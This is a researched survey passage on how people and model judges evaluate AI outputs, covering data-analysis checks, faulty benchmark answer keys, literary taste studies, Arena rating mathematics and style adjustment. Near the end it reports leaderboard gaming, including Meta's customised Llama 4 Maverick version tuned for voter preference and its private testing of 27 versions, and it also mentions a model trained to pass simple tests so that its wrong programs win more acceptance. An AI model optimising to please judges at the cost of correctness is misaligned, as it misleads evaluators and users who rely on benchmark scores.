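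Many of the alternatives were technical, which may have distracted people from a simple flaw. But on four other tasks, people who saw alternatives found the most flaws, even though the alternatives had little to do with those flaws. Each group had only nine or ten people, so all of these differences, including the one on pricing, could be due to chance.

The study has other limits. No data scientists judged the same analyses, so the study can't show how much better they would have done. It also included no sound analyses, so it doesn't show how often people would reject good work. People might catch more flaws when the data comes from their own company, and a current model would probably make fewer of these mistakes. But the warnings and the bonus make it hard to blame the results on carelessness or blind trust.

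A reviewer can discover that most of the price range is missing by comparing the analysis with the request, much as Kaufman and Murali's programmers compared assertions with descriptions. The missing holidays can't be found this way, because they appear in neither the request nor the analysis.

### How analysts and researchers check

In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, Gu, Shang and colleagues (2024) watched 22 employees of a large software company, all of whom analyse data at work, check analyses by an earlier AI tool. Participants could see the code, a plain-language explanation and the data at every stage. They began 41 of 52 checks by looking at the steps the AI had taken. Once something looked wrong, they often checked the data to see whether the numbers made sense.

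General knowledge helped some participants notice possible errors. One saw *Jurassic World* on a list of Bollywood films, and another thought 2,800 flights a day sounded like too many. But relying on the AI's account of its own work could mislead people. In a task to find how many items bought in November had been returned, the AI counted units when it should have counted different products. One participant worked through the original data by hand but used the AI's explanation and code to decide what the answer should look like, and so accepted the AI's answer when the two results matched.

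*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analysed 506 written accounts from researchers, nearly all in the United States. Each account described one occasion when the researcher used AI for programming and how they decided whether the output was acceptable.

| Check mentioned | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Running the code | 52.8% |
| Inspecting the output | 22.5% |
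| Reading the code | 19.4% |
| Looking at a chart | 16.2% |
| Using knowledge of the subject or intuition | 11.1% |
| Running automated tests | 2.8% |
| Asking another person to review it | 2.0% |

Researchers' confidence that they could evaluate the output wasn't reliably related to which checks they mentioned or how many. It was more closely related to their confidence in the AI tool and in their ability to do the task alone.

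The two studies don't show that checking has become less careful. Gu and colleagues gave people an analysis to check and told them it might contain errors, while the surveyed researchers were recalling ordinary work and may have left out checks they had made. Most of those researchers also weren't using agents that can test their own code when they were surveyed in 2025. Still, for most data work, running the code is weak evidence that the analysis is correct.

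O'Brien and colleagues find it more useful to ask whether a check brings in evidence from outside the exchange between the person and the AI. A calculation by hand does, unlike asking the AI to explain its code. One researcher made two small data files with obvious answers and ran the code on them. The shop owner could do the same with ten invented orders, two of them returned. This would expose double counting, but not a poor choice of comparison month.

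### When the answer key is wrong

Benchmark builders avoid much of this difficulty by asking only questions with one fixed answer. *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (2026) does this and acknowledges that it excludes open-ended analysis. Even then, many of the answers are wrong.

In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin and Zhu (2026) audited two benchmarks in which an AI system turns a question into a database query. An AI agent flagged suspicious items, and people who knew the query language made the final decisions. The audit found faults in 263 of 498 questions (53%) from BIRD and 76 of 121 (63%) from Spider 2.0-Snow. These figures include ambiguous questions as well as wrong answers. One question asked about pupils in grades 1 to 12, but the reference query used enrolment figures that included kindergarten.

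To measure the effect, Jin and Zhu took 100 random questions from BIRD, corrected the 48 that were faulty and tested 16 systems again. The system CHESS rose from 62% to 81%, and from seventh place to joint first, while the previous leader fell to seventh. On 12 questions, correcting only the reference query turned CHESS's fail into a pass, and on 11 of these its original query already matched the correction. Other systems lost marks because they had made the same mistakes as the people who wrote the answer key. The 19-point change is hard to dismiss, although small differences between systems mean little with only 100 questions.

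An agent can understand the data and still fail because of what the answer key expects. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026), an audit of a benchmark for preparing data, describes an agent that gave Aruba's growth rate as 0.0441 when the key expected 4.41, the same number as a percentage. A person would have recognised the two numbers as equivalent, but the automatic check failed the agent on all 178 values in the "growth rate" column. The audit attributes 33% of the mismatched columns to problems with the benchmark.

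### Which knowledge catches which flaw

Knowing the business and knowing statistics help a judge catch different flaws. A marketer is more likely to object that the company can't control a competitor's advertising, while a statistician is more likely to see that an analysis of lasting growth has to compare sales with marketing in earlier weeks. A judge who is expert in only one may pass an analysis that fails on the other.

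Jin and Zhu's audit points to a third kind of knowledge, which is how the particular database works. About 58% of the faulty BIRD questions involved a misunderstanding of the data or its layout, while only 11% involved a mistake about the subject. In one database, an event's budget could be spread over several rows, so a query that read a single row gave too small a figure. An accountant or statistician who had never seen the database could easily miss this. In a small shop, the person who enters the orders may be the only one who knows that a returned order appears twice.

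People also have to use what they know, which the marketers who overlooked holidays failed to do. One remedy, which Virk and Liu didn't test, is to write down what a good analysis should cover before reading the AI's version. The shop owner might list the roadworks, the school holidays and the returned orders, then check the report for each one.

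## Creative writing: trained readers and general readers

A marketer who overlooks the holidays in a sales analysis will usually accept the correction once someone mentions them. Readers of fiction are often harder to correct, because someone who loved a story can agree that it is full of clichés and still love it. This makes it unclear whether either group is mistaken when readers with literary training disagree with the public about a story. The answer affects whose verdict a test of AI writing should use.

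### Hume's critics and the reader's pleasure

David Hume's essay "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757) is the best-known argument that readers can be mistaken. Hume accepts that beauty depends on how people respond to a work, but denies that all responses are equally good. For instance, he argues that it would seem absurd to rank the minor poet John Ogilby with Milton.

Hume retells a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste wine from a barrel. One notices a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. Everybody laughs at them until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather strap. Hume calls this ability to notice small things delicacy. He thinks a good critic needs it, along with good sense, practice, wide experience of other works for comparison, and freedom from prejudice. He defines the standard of taste as the joint verdict of people with these qualities.

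Even good critics can disagree without any of them being wrong, because their temperaments or the customs of their countries differ. Hume says a reader might prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty. Critics of the same period can also share a prejudice. Hume thought Joseph Addison was obviously a better writer than John Bunyan, and few critics would agree now.

Jeremy Bentham took the opposing view in *The Rationale of Reward* (1825), arguing that if the children's game of push-pin gives more pleasure than poetry, it is worth more. On this view, readers can't be wrong about a story they enjoy, and a critic's opinion counts for no more than anyone else's. But pleasures change with experience, and John Stuart Mill argued in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that the better of two pleasures is the one preferred by nearly everyone who knows both. Applying Mill's test to fiction would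 give more weight to people who have read widely, so a standard based on pleasure can also favor judges like Hume's critics.

Whether trained readers are more reliable judges depends largely on whether they notice things that others miss or just like different things. The discovery of the key proved that the wine tasters were right about a fact. Similarly, a reader who misses a contradiction in a plot has made a factual mistake, while one who notices it and doesn't mind just has different taste.

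### The psychologists' working answer

Psychologists who study creativity need to measure it even though philosophers haven't agreed on what it is. In the consensual assessment technique, which Teresa Amabile published in 1982, a work counts as creative to the extent that people familiar with the field independently agree that it is. The judges receive no definition of creativity. They see the works in random order and compare them with one another instead of with masterpieces.

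James Kaufman, John Baer and colleagues tested whether non-experts could replace experts as judges of creative writing. In 2008 they compared 10 experts' ratings of 205 poems with those of 106 non-experts, and found a correlation of only about 0.2. The non-experts also agreed poorly with one another. A similar study of short stories a year later found a correlation of about 0.7 between the two groups. Perhaps the results differed because most people get plenty of practice with stories, from novels and television, but little with poems. The results suggest that no single rule about who can judge creative writing applies to all of its forms.

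The technique uses agreement among experts as its standard, so it can't show that the experts are wrong. In *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks*, Tan, Choy and colleagues (2026) reject it for AI models because it needs so many human ratings. Their model judges instead score stories for coherence, realism and whether the plot reaches the required ending. These criteria are easier to agree on, but they leave out most of what makes a story good.

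### The same texts for both groups

Comparing trained readers with the public requires both groups to read the same texts, as they did in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025). The researchers recruited 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes, nearly all of whom had or were studying for a Master of Fine Arts degree. Three writers imitated each of 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Virginia Woolf, for $75 a text. For each author, the writers received 20 extracts, a description of the style and a summary of a passage, and wrote their own version of the passage in up to 450 words.

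The AI texts came from two methods:

- **Prompting.** GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions as the writers.
- **Fine-tuning.** For 30 living authors, the researchers trained GPT-4o further on each author's books, leaving out the passage it would have to imitate.

Readers saw a human text and an AI text without labels and chose the better written one. In separate comparisons, they saw the author's original passage as well and chose the closer imitation. The trained readers were the 28 writers, none of whom judged their own work. The general readers were 516 people with college degrees, recruited through a crowdsourcing site. Three trained readers and about 20 general readers judged each pair. Of the 10,920 judgements, 5,460 were about quality, and trained readers made only 720 of those.

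| AI text | Readers | Odds ratio for quality | Chose the AI text | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | Trained | 0.13 | 27% | 0.41 |
| Prompted | General | 1.82 | 57% | 0.08 |
| Fine-tuned | Trained | 1.87 | 58% | 0.67 |
| Fine-tuned | General | 5.42 | 70% | 0.12 |

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 75% chance means odds of 3. An odds ratio divides one set of odds by another. Here it is the odds that a reader chose the AI text divided by the odds that they chose the human one. Above 1, it favours the AI, and below 1, it favours the human. If *p* is the share of readers who chose the AI text, then

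odds ratio = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] ÷ [(1 − *p*) / *p*] = [*p* / (1 − *p*)]²

These odds ratios make preferences look stronger than they are, because each is the square of how many times as often readers chose one text over the other. General readers picked the fine-tuned text 70% of the time, or 2.3 times as often as the human one, which gives an odds ratio of 5.42. Chakrabarty and colleagues report that trained readers had a six- to eight-fold preference for human writing over prompted text, but these readers chose the human text only about 2.7 times as often.

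Even so, the two groups clearly disagreed about prompted text, most of all about GPT-4o, whose texts won 62% of comparisons among general readers and 19% among trained readers. Trained readers chose Claude's texts much more often, 43% of the time, which is close enough to 50% that the shortfall could be due to chance. Their overall rejection of prompted AI text therefore came mainly from their judgments of the other two models.

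Both groups preferred the fine-tuned AI's writing on average, general readers by a wider margin. The results varied by author. With both groups combined, the AI won 93% of the quality comparisons for Cheryl Strayed but 49% for Kazuo Ishiguro. For Tony Tulathimutte, it won 56% of the comparisons on quality and 18% of those on closeness to the original.

The study's title compares the AI with "expert human writers", but these writers were paid to imitate other authors. The comparison doesn't show that readers would prefer the AI text to the imitated authors' own work or to what the 28 writers would write in their own voices. The researchers also had GPT-4o correct grammar, awkward phrasing and inconsistencies in the fine-tuned texts, while some of the human texts still contained misspellings. The fine-tuned half of the study depends on only 30 AI texts, one per author, all by models that are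 now old.

### Careless judging or varied taste?

A kappa of 0.08 means that general readers agreed little more than they would have by chance. On prompted text, any two of them gave the same verdict about 55% of the time, while two trained readers agreed about three quarters of the time. Chakrabarty and colleagues expected this and attribute it to the public's diverse tastes, but careless judging would also produce a low kappa.

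Kappa alone can't show whether readers disagree because they judge hastily or because their tastes differ. Suppose that one text in every pair really is better and that each reader, judging hastily, picks it 64% of the time. Two readers then agree 0.64² + 0.36² ≈ 54% of the time, which gives a kappa of about 0.08. Now suppose instead that everyone reads carefully and 64% of people prefer the same text in each pair. The agreement rate and kappa are the same as before.

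To guard against carelessness, the researchers required readers to give reasons for each choice, with evidence from the text, and excluded people who had an AI write their reasons or who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison. But the 30-second minimum is low, because reading two 450-word texts properly takes several minutes.

The results give better evidence that most general readers were not choosing at random. When they judged which imitation was closer to the original, they chose the fine-tuned AI text 80% of the time and the human text 20%. Random choices would split evenly between the two, so at most 40% of the verdicts can have been random. Nearly all of these readers also judged quality, so it is unlikely that most of them were clicking blindly on those questions.

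That leaves room for a good deal of carelessness as well as varied taste. The study didn't show people the same pair again a few weeks later, which would have helped to tell the two apart, because a reader with settled tastes would usually choose the same text again. Either way, one general reader's choice is very little help in predicting what the next will prefer, and it takes many readers to find out what the public likes.

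The trained readers may have agreed more because they noticed the same merits and faults, or because they had learned the same tastes. One of them said in a later interview that the "homogenizing voice of AI" was no different from the "homogenizing impulse" of creative-writing programmes. All the trained readers were living in the United States and most were between 25 and 35, so they aren't the varied panel of critics Hume had in mind. Still, their kappas of 0.41 and 0.67 are higher than the physicians' 0.36 in HealthBench. The tasks are too different for a close comparison, but people don't always agree less on a subjective task than on a factual one.

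### Did trained readers judge quality or spot the AI?

Trained readers might have rejected prompted text because they recognised it as AI writing. To investigate this, Chakrabarty and colleagues ran every text through Pangram, a program that estimates how likely a text is to be AI-written. It flagged 97% of the prompted texts as AI, 3% of the fine-tuned texts and none of the human ones.

Trained readers were much less likely to choose texts with high detection scores, and this pattern disappeared after fine-tuning. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning removes the quirks that had counted against AI text. This is plausible, but the analysis is weaker evidence for it than it seems. Nearly every human text scored close to 0 and nearly every prompted text close to 1, so the score was almost equivalent to a label of human or AI authorship. On the researchers' logarithmic scale, going from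 a score of 0 to 1 lowered trained readers' preference by 2.01, almost the same as the 2.02 drop for AI authorship. After fine-tuning, Pangram flagged about one text in 30, so there was hardly any variation left to analyse.

In a second analysis, which looked at features of the writing, the density of clichés accounted for about 16% of the link between detection scores and trained readers' choices. Three measured features together accounted for about 25%, leaving most of the link unexplained. A cliché is both a sign of AI and a fault that a critic would mark down in anyone's work, so a reader who penalises it may be reacting to signs of AI, to weak writing, or to both.

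The readers' written reasons suggest that they at least looked at the writing. In one GPT-4o text, a man sends an email he has long dreaded sending, and nothing much happens. The text compares the weeks that follow to an overcooked spaghetti noodle. Two of the three trained readers separately objected to this simile, and two objected that the ending explained what the passage had already shown. Anyone can check these specific complaints against the text. But people can also recognise a style first and find the reasons afterwards.

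The fine-tuned texts offer some further evidence. When fine-tuning had removed the usual signs of AI writing, trained readers chose the AI text slightly more often than the human one, so they had no objection to AI writing that they couldn't recognise. It would help to ask readers who they thought had written each text, or to compare AI texts with human texts that contain as many clichés.

The trained readers had also written the human texts, so they had a reason to favour human writing if they suspected that the other text came from an AI, much as GDPval's graders had a stake in the result. They may also have liked texts by people from similar courses because they had learned to write in similar ways. Neither bias can explain why they preferred the texts from fine-tuned models, since both would favour the human texts. Critics who hadn't written any of the texts would have been more reliable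 judges of those from prompted models.

### What each group values

A companion study, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), examines the reasons more closely. It uses the same 28 trained readers but only 131 general readers, and decides each comparison by majority vote. Trained readers preferred the human text to the prompted AI's in 83% of comparisons. When the AI was fine-tuned, trained readers preferred its text in 62% of comparisons and general readers in 69%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The main study, with its larger sample, did find a significant difference.

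General readers often praised writing that flowed well and was easy to follow. Trained readers wrote more, about 126 words per judgement compared with 79, and discussed the narrator's voice, the characters' inner lives and particular images. One pair of texts included the fine-tuned model's version of the story about the email. A trained reader admired how its narration let the character's slangy voice come through. A general reader found the same conversational style hard to follow, had to reread parts of it, and preferred the plainer text. Both readers noticed the style but disagreed about whether it was worth the extra effort of reading it.

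The instructions for judging quality asked people to consider coherence, "natural and smooth writing", and how well the text achieved its goals, so general readers who chose the smoother text were following them. A trained reader who rewarded a strange or difficult voice was arguably applying a standard that the instructions didn't mention, except perhaps under "goals". Different instructions, such as asking which text people would rather continue reading, might have changed the size of the gap.

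Whether a reader's response counts as a mistake can also depend on the question they were asked. A general reader complained that the sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace were unbearably long. That can't be corrected if the question is what the reader likes, but it would be an error if the question is how well the text imitates Wallace, who was famous for long sentences.

A few weeks after the judging, Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the writers and showed them cases in which they had unknowingly preferred AI writing. Several were upset. One had expected to recognize AI writing and was "pretty horrified". Another admitted to having looked mainly for readability, and worried about having chosen the easier text over the more original one. This writer had found a mistake by their own standards, so identifying it didn't require deciding whose standards were right.

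Others changed their account of what makes writing valuable, putting more weight on the experience and effort behind it, or on the reader's sense of another mind at work. If that is part of a story's value, unlabelled comparisons exclude it by design. They can show which text people prefer without knowing its origin, but not which they would value more if they knew. The writers had an obvious motive to revise their views after losing to a machine, but readers may still care who wrote a book. Chakrabarty and colleagues leave open whether labels would change the public's preference. They also cite a *New York Times* quiz without labels in which 54% of more than 86,000 participants preferred the AI passages. People chose whether to take the quiz, so the sample isn't representative, but the result is similar to the 57% in the researchers' own study.

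### Two kinds of reader

Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, argue that studies of AI fiction contradict one another because readers' tastes vary. They combined five earlier datasets, with 1,471 stories and 101 readers, and measured 17 features of each story, such as sentence length, variety of vocabulary and changes in emotional tone. For each reader, they trained a small statistical model to predict which of two stories that person had rated higher, and recorded which features helped most with the prediction. They then used a program to group readers with similar priorities, without giving it data on who was an expert.

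The readers fell into two groups. In the first, mostly lay readers, the most useful features included sentence structure, vocabulary and ease of reading. In the second, mostly critics and professional writers, they included variety of themes, sentence rhythm and emotional tone. Literature students appeared in both groups. The split suggests that an average over all readers could describe a taste that hardly any of them has.

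However, the groups may partly reflect differences between the stories, because lay readers and experts judged different texts, often on different scales. Business students preferred the AI text in about 58% of comparisons between a small model's film synopses and those of average writers. Critics preferred AI text in only 2% of comparisons with stories from *The New Yorker*. Those percentages would differ even if everybody had the same taste. Marco and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from their data what causes the preferences, and that their features leave out things like a story's references to other works. Their results fit the reasons that readers gave Chakrabarty and Dhillon, but the experiment in which both groups read the same texts is much stronger evidence that lay readers and experts have different preferences.

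### Can models predict what readers prefer?

Model judges did poorly in early results. A 2024 study described in *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) found almost no correlation between their scores on a test of story creativity and experts' verdicts. The experts agreed only moderately with one another, with a kappa of 0.41.

A judge can do well on such tests by spotting errors, without having any taste. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tries to prevent this with 1,800 pairs of texts, in English and Chinese, from eight genres including fiction, poetry and advertising copy. The researchers removed texts with serious errors and tried to match the lengths within each pair. Annotators with eight hours of training scored each text from "fundamentally flawed" to "creative", and a pair stayed in the test only if at least two of three preferred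 the same text. Guessing would match their preference half the time.

Fourteen model judges averaged 53.9%. Developers also train reward models to score outputs so that other models can learn from the scores. The standard kind averaged 52.7%. One that writes out its reasoning before scoring reached 81.8% in English, and about 90% on English fiction, but two others that also reason first reached only about 57% and 63% in English. The English texts that annotators preferred varied about three times as much in length as the ones they rejected, which may have given the best model a clue unrelated to style.

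Newer models haven't clearly done better. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested several models on 526 comparisons from the same collection, showing each pair in both orders. GPT-5.2 matched the annotators 53% of the time without a rubric and 57% with one. GLM-5.1 scored 59% without and 58% with, while the older and smaller Qwen3-32B reached 64%. With this many comparisons, the margin of error is about four points, so GPT-5.2's 53% may be no better than guessing. These figures cover all the genres together, and none of the models is among the strongest of late 2026.

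Models seem to predict popular taste more easily than trained taste. In Fein, Russo and colleagues' *LitBench* (2025), the strongest general-purpose judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, matched human preferences between stories 73% of the time, and reward models trained for the task reached 78%. According to *Beyond Correctness*, the preferences in *LitBench* come from Reddit upvotes. Upvote totals can depend on how many people saw a story as well as how good it was. The two tests also used different stories and judges, so they don't prove that popular taste is easier to predict.

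Model judges can do well on narrower questions. In *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash rated 200 stories on criteria such as whether the events followed logically and whether the story was complete. Its ratings had an average correlation of 0.44 with the median of three human annotators, compared with 0.40 between a single annotator and the median of the other two. On these criteria, the model was about as good as an extra person, though the comparison slightly favors the model because a median of three ratings is less noisy than a median of two.

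A model judge may favour stories written by AI. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), people rated human and AI stories much the same on nine of 11 qualities and preferred the AI stories on the other two, authenticity and elaboration. The model judge's scores differed significantly from people's on all 11 and favoured the AI stories. The judge wasn't told who wrote each story, but withholding that information may not be enough to prevent bias. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) finds that the leading models can tell from a single sample whether a person or an AI wrote it.

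Model judges might also favour AI stories because they favour predictable writing. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) tested whether this preference comes from post-training, which turns a model that only continues text into an assistant. Post-training made models' own very short stories more predictable but hardly changed how much the models favoured predictable stories when judging. The bias towards AI writing therefore probably has some other cause.

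A better judge would still have to predict a particular group's taste, because trained and general readers disagree. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment, general readers chose the prompted GPT-4o text over the human text in 62% of their verdicts, while trained readers did so in 19%.

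## What benchmark scores and preference rankings show about models

General readers and trained readers ranked GPT-4o and the human writers in opposite orders, perhaps only because the two groups of readers have different tastes. On questions with right answers, a judge's mistakes can also reverse the ranking of two models.

### How a judge's mistakes change a score

Suppose a judge passes 75% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones. Model A is truly right 60% of the time and model B 70%. Their scores are:

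- A: 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 65%
- B: 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 67.5%

B still leads, but by 2.5 points instead of 10. If A's wrong answers are more persuasive and the judge passes 65% of them, A scores 0.45 + 0.26 = 71% and overtakes B.

In general, if a model is right on a share *p* of the questions, and the judge passes a share *s* of its right answers and *f* of its wrong ones, then

score = *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f* = *f* + *p*(*s* − *f*)

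If *s* and *f* are the same for both models, the gap between their scores is the true gap times (*s* − *f*), which here is 0.25. The value of *s* − *f* is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one who guesses. The non-experts in Palod and colleagues' study accepted 61% of right answers and 53% of wrong ones when they saw no explanation, so they would have shrunk a ten-point gap to less than one point.

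Random error falls only with the square root of the number of questions, so a benchmark needs about 16 times as many questions to detect a gap a quarter as large. But extra questions don't correct for a judge that is more lenient with one model. In the example, A overtakes B once the judge passes more than about 56% of A's wrong answers, compared with 50% of B's. A difference of this size is realistic, since training a model to pass simple tests raised students' acceptance of its wrong programs by 18 points in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

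Anyone who knows *s* and *f* can work back to the true accuracy:

*p* = (score − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

For B, this gives (0.675 − 0.5) / 0.25 = 70%. But each model needs its own *f*. If the judge passed 65% of A's wrong answers and someone used 50% instead, they would estimate A's accuracy at 84% when it is actually 60%.

Automatic checks can also be unfair to one model. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis at first rejected multiple-choice answers in the form "The best answer is A". According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), accepting them raised Llama 4 Scout from 36 to 43 on the firm's overall index, but Llama 4 Maverick only from 49 to 50. This scoring change narrowed the gap between the two models from 13 points to seven.

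### From votes to ratings

The Bradley–Terry model, which turns votes into scores, makes a model's chance of winning depend only on its lead over the other model. On the scale that Arena publishes, which is borrowed from chess,

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*b* − *a*)/400))

where *a* and *b* are the two models' scores.

| A's lead in points | Chance that A wins |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 51% |
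| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

With only two models, the scores that best fit the votes come from a simple formula. If model A wins 60 of 100 votes, it leads by 400 × log₁₀(60/40), or about 70 points. With many models, a program fits all the scores together, so beating a strong opponent raises a score more than beating a weak one. A tie counts as half a win for each side.

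Only the differences between Arena scores are meaningful. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) explains that Arena set the level of its scale by fixing the score of one older model, Mixtral, at 1,114. Arena could add 500 points to every score without changing any prediction.

The method can also compare models that have never been compared directly. If A beats B by two to one and B beats C by two to one, it predicts that A will beat C by four to one, or 80% of the time. The prediction can be wrong if, for example, C is good at the things A is bad at.

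Careless voting affects these scores much as a poor judge affects a benchmark. If careful voters would choose A over B 75% of the time, A would lead by 191 points. If half the voters chose at random instead, A would win 62.5% of the votes and lead by only 89 points. Random votes alone don't reverse the order, except by chance in a small sample, but voters who share a liking for one model's style can reverse it.

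### Experts' votes on experts' questions

If ordinary users miss errors that experts notice, a ranking based on experts' votes should look different. In November 2025 Arena, then called LMArena, launched Arena Expert, a ranking that uses only the hardest requests from expert users. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compares it with the general ranking, using data from 1 December 2025:

| | General requests | Expert requests |
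|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1460 | 1545 |
| Grok 4.1 | 1465 | 1440 |
| Opus 4.5's expected win rate | 49% | 65% |

The last row comes from the formula, which gives 1 / (1 + 10^(−105/400)), or about 65%, for a 105-point lead. So the two models were nearly tied among users in general but clearly separated among experts, although Grok would still win about one expert vote in three.

LMArena attributes the difference to experts' higher standards. But experts also ask different questions, and Opus may be better at hard ones. Models that reason at length before answering gained a median of 15 points with experts, while the others lost nine, which suggests that question difficulty matters. Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because Opus 4.5 gained 85 points without this reasoning and only 52 with it.

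Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*, found that users' questions and model preferences differ by profession. They studied Showdown, a ranking run by Scale AI, and took voters' job titles from their résumés. About 61% of medical professionals' questions on medicine and 51% of legal professionals' questions on law were highly difficult, much larger shares than for other users. Profession also helped predict which model people preferred, even after the researchers adjusted for topic. In votes on coding, for instance, software engineers rated the Claude 4.5 models higher than others did.

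Even that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of who is judging, because an engineer and a marketer who both ask about code rarely ask the same thing. A cleaner test would be to have non-experts judge the answers to the experts' questions. If they also chose Opus over Grok about 65% of the time, the questions would explain the difference, whereas an even split would mean that the difference came from the judges.

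### Standards that rise over time

Judges can also change while the models stay the same. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 1,260,967 Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They used only models with fixed versions, so any change in the verdicts on a pair of models had to come from the voters, their requests or the site.

For the same pair of models, the share of votes saying that both answers were bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average of 17.1% over the whole period. Fourteen pairs had plenty of votes in both 2023 and 2024, and the share rose in all of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. But when voters did pick a winner, they chose the stronger model about as often at the end of 2024's data as at the start. (The stronger model's share had fallen in the first months after May 2023, when votes were few.)

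The same voters became harsher over time, and people who joined later were harsher from their first vote. The trend was smaller but still clear for easy requests in English, at 1.30 points a month. Chen and colleagues conclude that people's standards rose as AI models in general improved. Their data didn't include the text of the requests, so they could adjust only for labels such as subject and difficulty. They also can't tell whether voters demanded more or had become better at noticing flaws. If voters had become better at noticing flaws, their later verdicts would be more accurate as well as harsher.

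Across the whole site, the two trends nearly cancelled out. A typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score 78% against one from May 2023, yet the share of "both are bad" votes rose slightly, from 19.4% to 20.6%. A reader who saw only the vote shares might have thought that AI had made no progress.

A platform can correct for this by keeping some old models in the voting as fixed references. Suppose voters reject both answers in 20% of a product's comparisons in January and 26% in June, while the rate for pairs of unchanged reference models rises from 15% to 20%. Rising standards then account for five points of the product's six-point increase, leaving one to explain. Chen and colleagues tested this on 18 fixed models, estimating the drift for each from pairs that didn't include it. The correction cut the average monthly rise from 1.40 points to 0.19.

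Whether to correct for the drift depends on what the score is for. A company should remove the drift to find out whether an update damaged its product, but leave it in to find out whether its customers are satisfied now.

This drift is less likely to change the order of models than the distances between their scores. Chen and colleagues count a "both are bad" vote as half a win for each model when they calculate scores. Suppose the stronger model wins two thirds of the votes that pick a winner. If the share of votes that pick a winner falls from 64% to 50%, the stronger model's lead shrinks from about 75 points to 58, although neither model has changed.

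### Adjusting for style

Arena also tries to separate what voters think of an answer's content from their liking for its length and formatting. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang describe the method in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*. They add a term for style to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b* + *γz*))

Here the scores are on the method's original scale, *z* measures how much the two answers differ in style, and *γ* is the effect of that difference on votes. For length,

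*z* = (length of A's answer − length of B's) / (length of A's answer + length of B's)

Dividing by the total length makes the difference relative to how long the answers are. Answers of 20 and 40 tokens (words or parts of words) differ by a third on this measure, but answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by only 2%. Other terms cover headings, bold text and lists.

Because each model's answers vary in length, the program can estimate *γ* and the models' scores at the same time. Suppose *γ* is 1 and two models, A and B, are equally good, but A's answers are always about three times as long as B's. Then *z* is 0.5 and A wins 62% of the votes. This would give A a lead of about 87 points on the published scale, which the adjustment would remove.

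Length had by far the largest effect of the features Li and colleagues tested. After the adjustment, the small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. Arena's *Sentiment Control* later also adjusted for emojis and tone. Answers with a very positive tone beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and very negative answers beat mildly negative ones 65% of the time. The second result probably comes from requests such as "Roast me", where the user asked for rudeness. In such cases, adjusting for tone would remove some of what made the answer good.

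Length raises the same problem, both here and in the correction that *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* applies to model judges. Vote data can't show how much of a longer solution's advantage comes from an extra step and how much from extra words. The adjusted score also estimates which model people would prefer if both wrote in the same style, although someone choosing a model will get its real style.

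Such adjustments don't correct for errors that nobody noticed. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that judges rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Adjusting for length might raise the ratings of the short answers, but it wouldn't lower the ratings of the false ones. Asking for separate ratings of accuracy and other qualities made model judges better, particularly on accuracy, but didn't significantly improve crowdworkers' judgments, possibly because they didn't know which facts were wrong.

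### The Llama 4 Maverick episode

In April 2025 Meta released its Llama 4 models. Its announcement, quoted in Willison's *Llama 4*, gave an Arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of Maverick. That version ranked second, while the downloadable version ranked 32nd.

Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles, including its long, emoji-filled answers. According to The Decoder, the site said Meta should have made clear that the version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later admitted that the results "were fudged a little bit" because the team had used different models for different benchmarks, as The Decoder reports in *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

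Adjusting for length and formatting moved the experimental version only from second place to fifth, so those features explain little of the difference between the two versions. The experimental version may also have had a tone that voters liked, which the later adjustment for emojis and tone partly addressed, or it may have given better answers. Neighbouring models often had very close scores, so a fall of 30 places can reflect a smaller difference in score than it suggests.

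The voters may have been right to prefer the answers they saw, but those answers came from a model that Meta hadn't released. Readers of the ranking needed to know exactly which version was tested to avoid applying its score to a released model.

### Picking the best of many attempts

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) identified 27 model versions that Meta tested privately on Arena before releasing Llama 4. A company that does this can publish only its best score.

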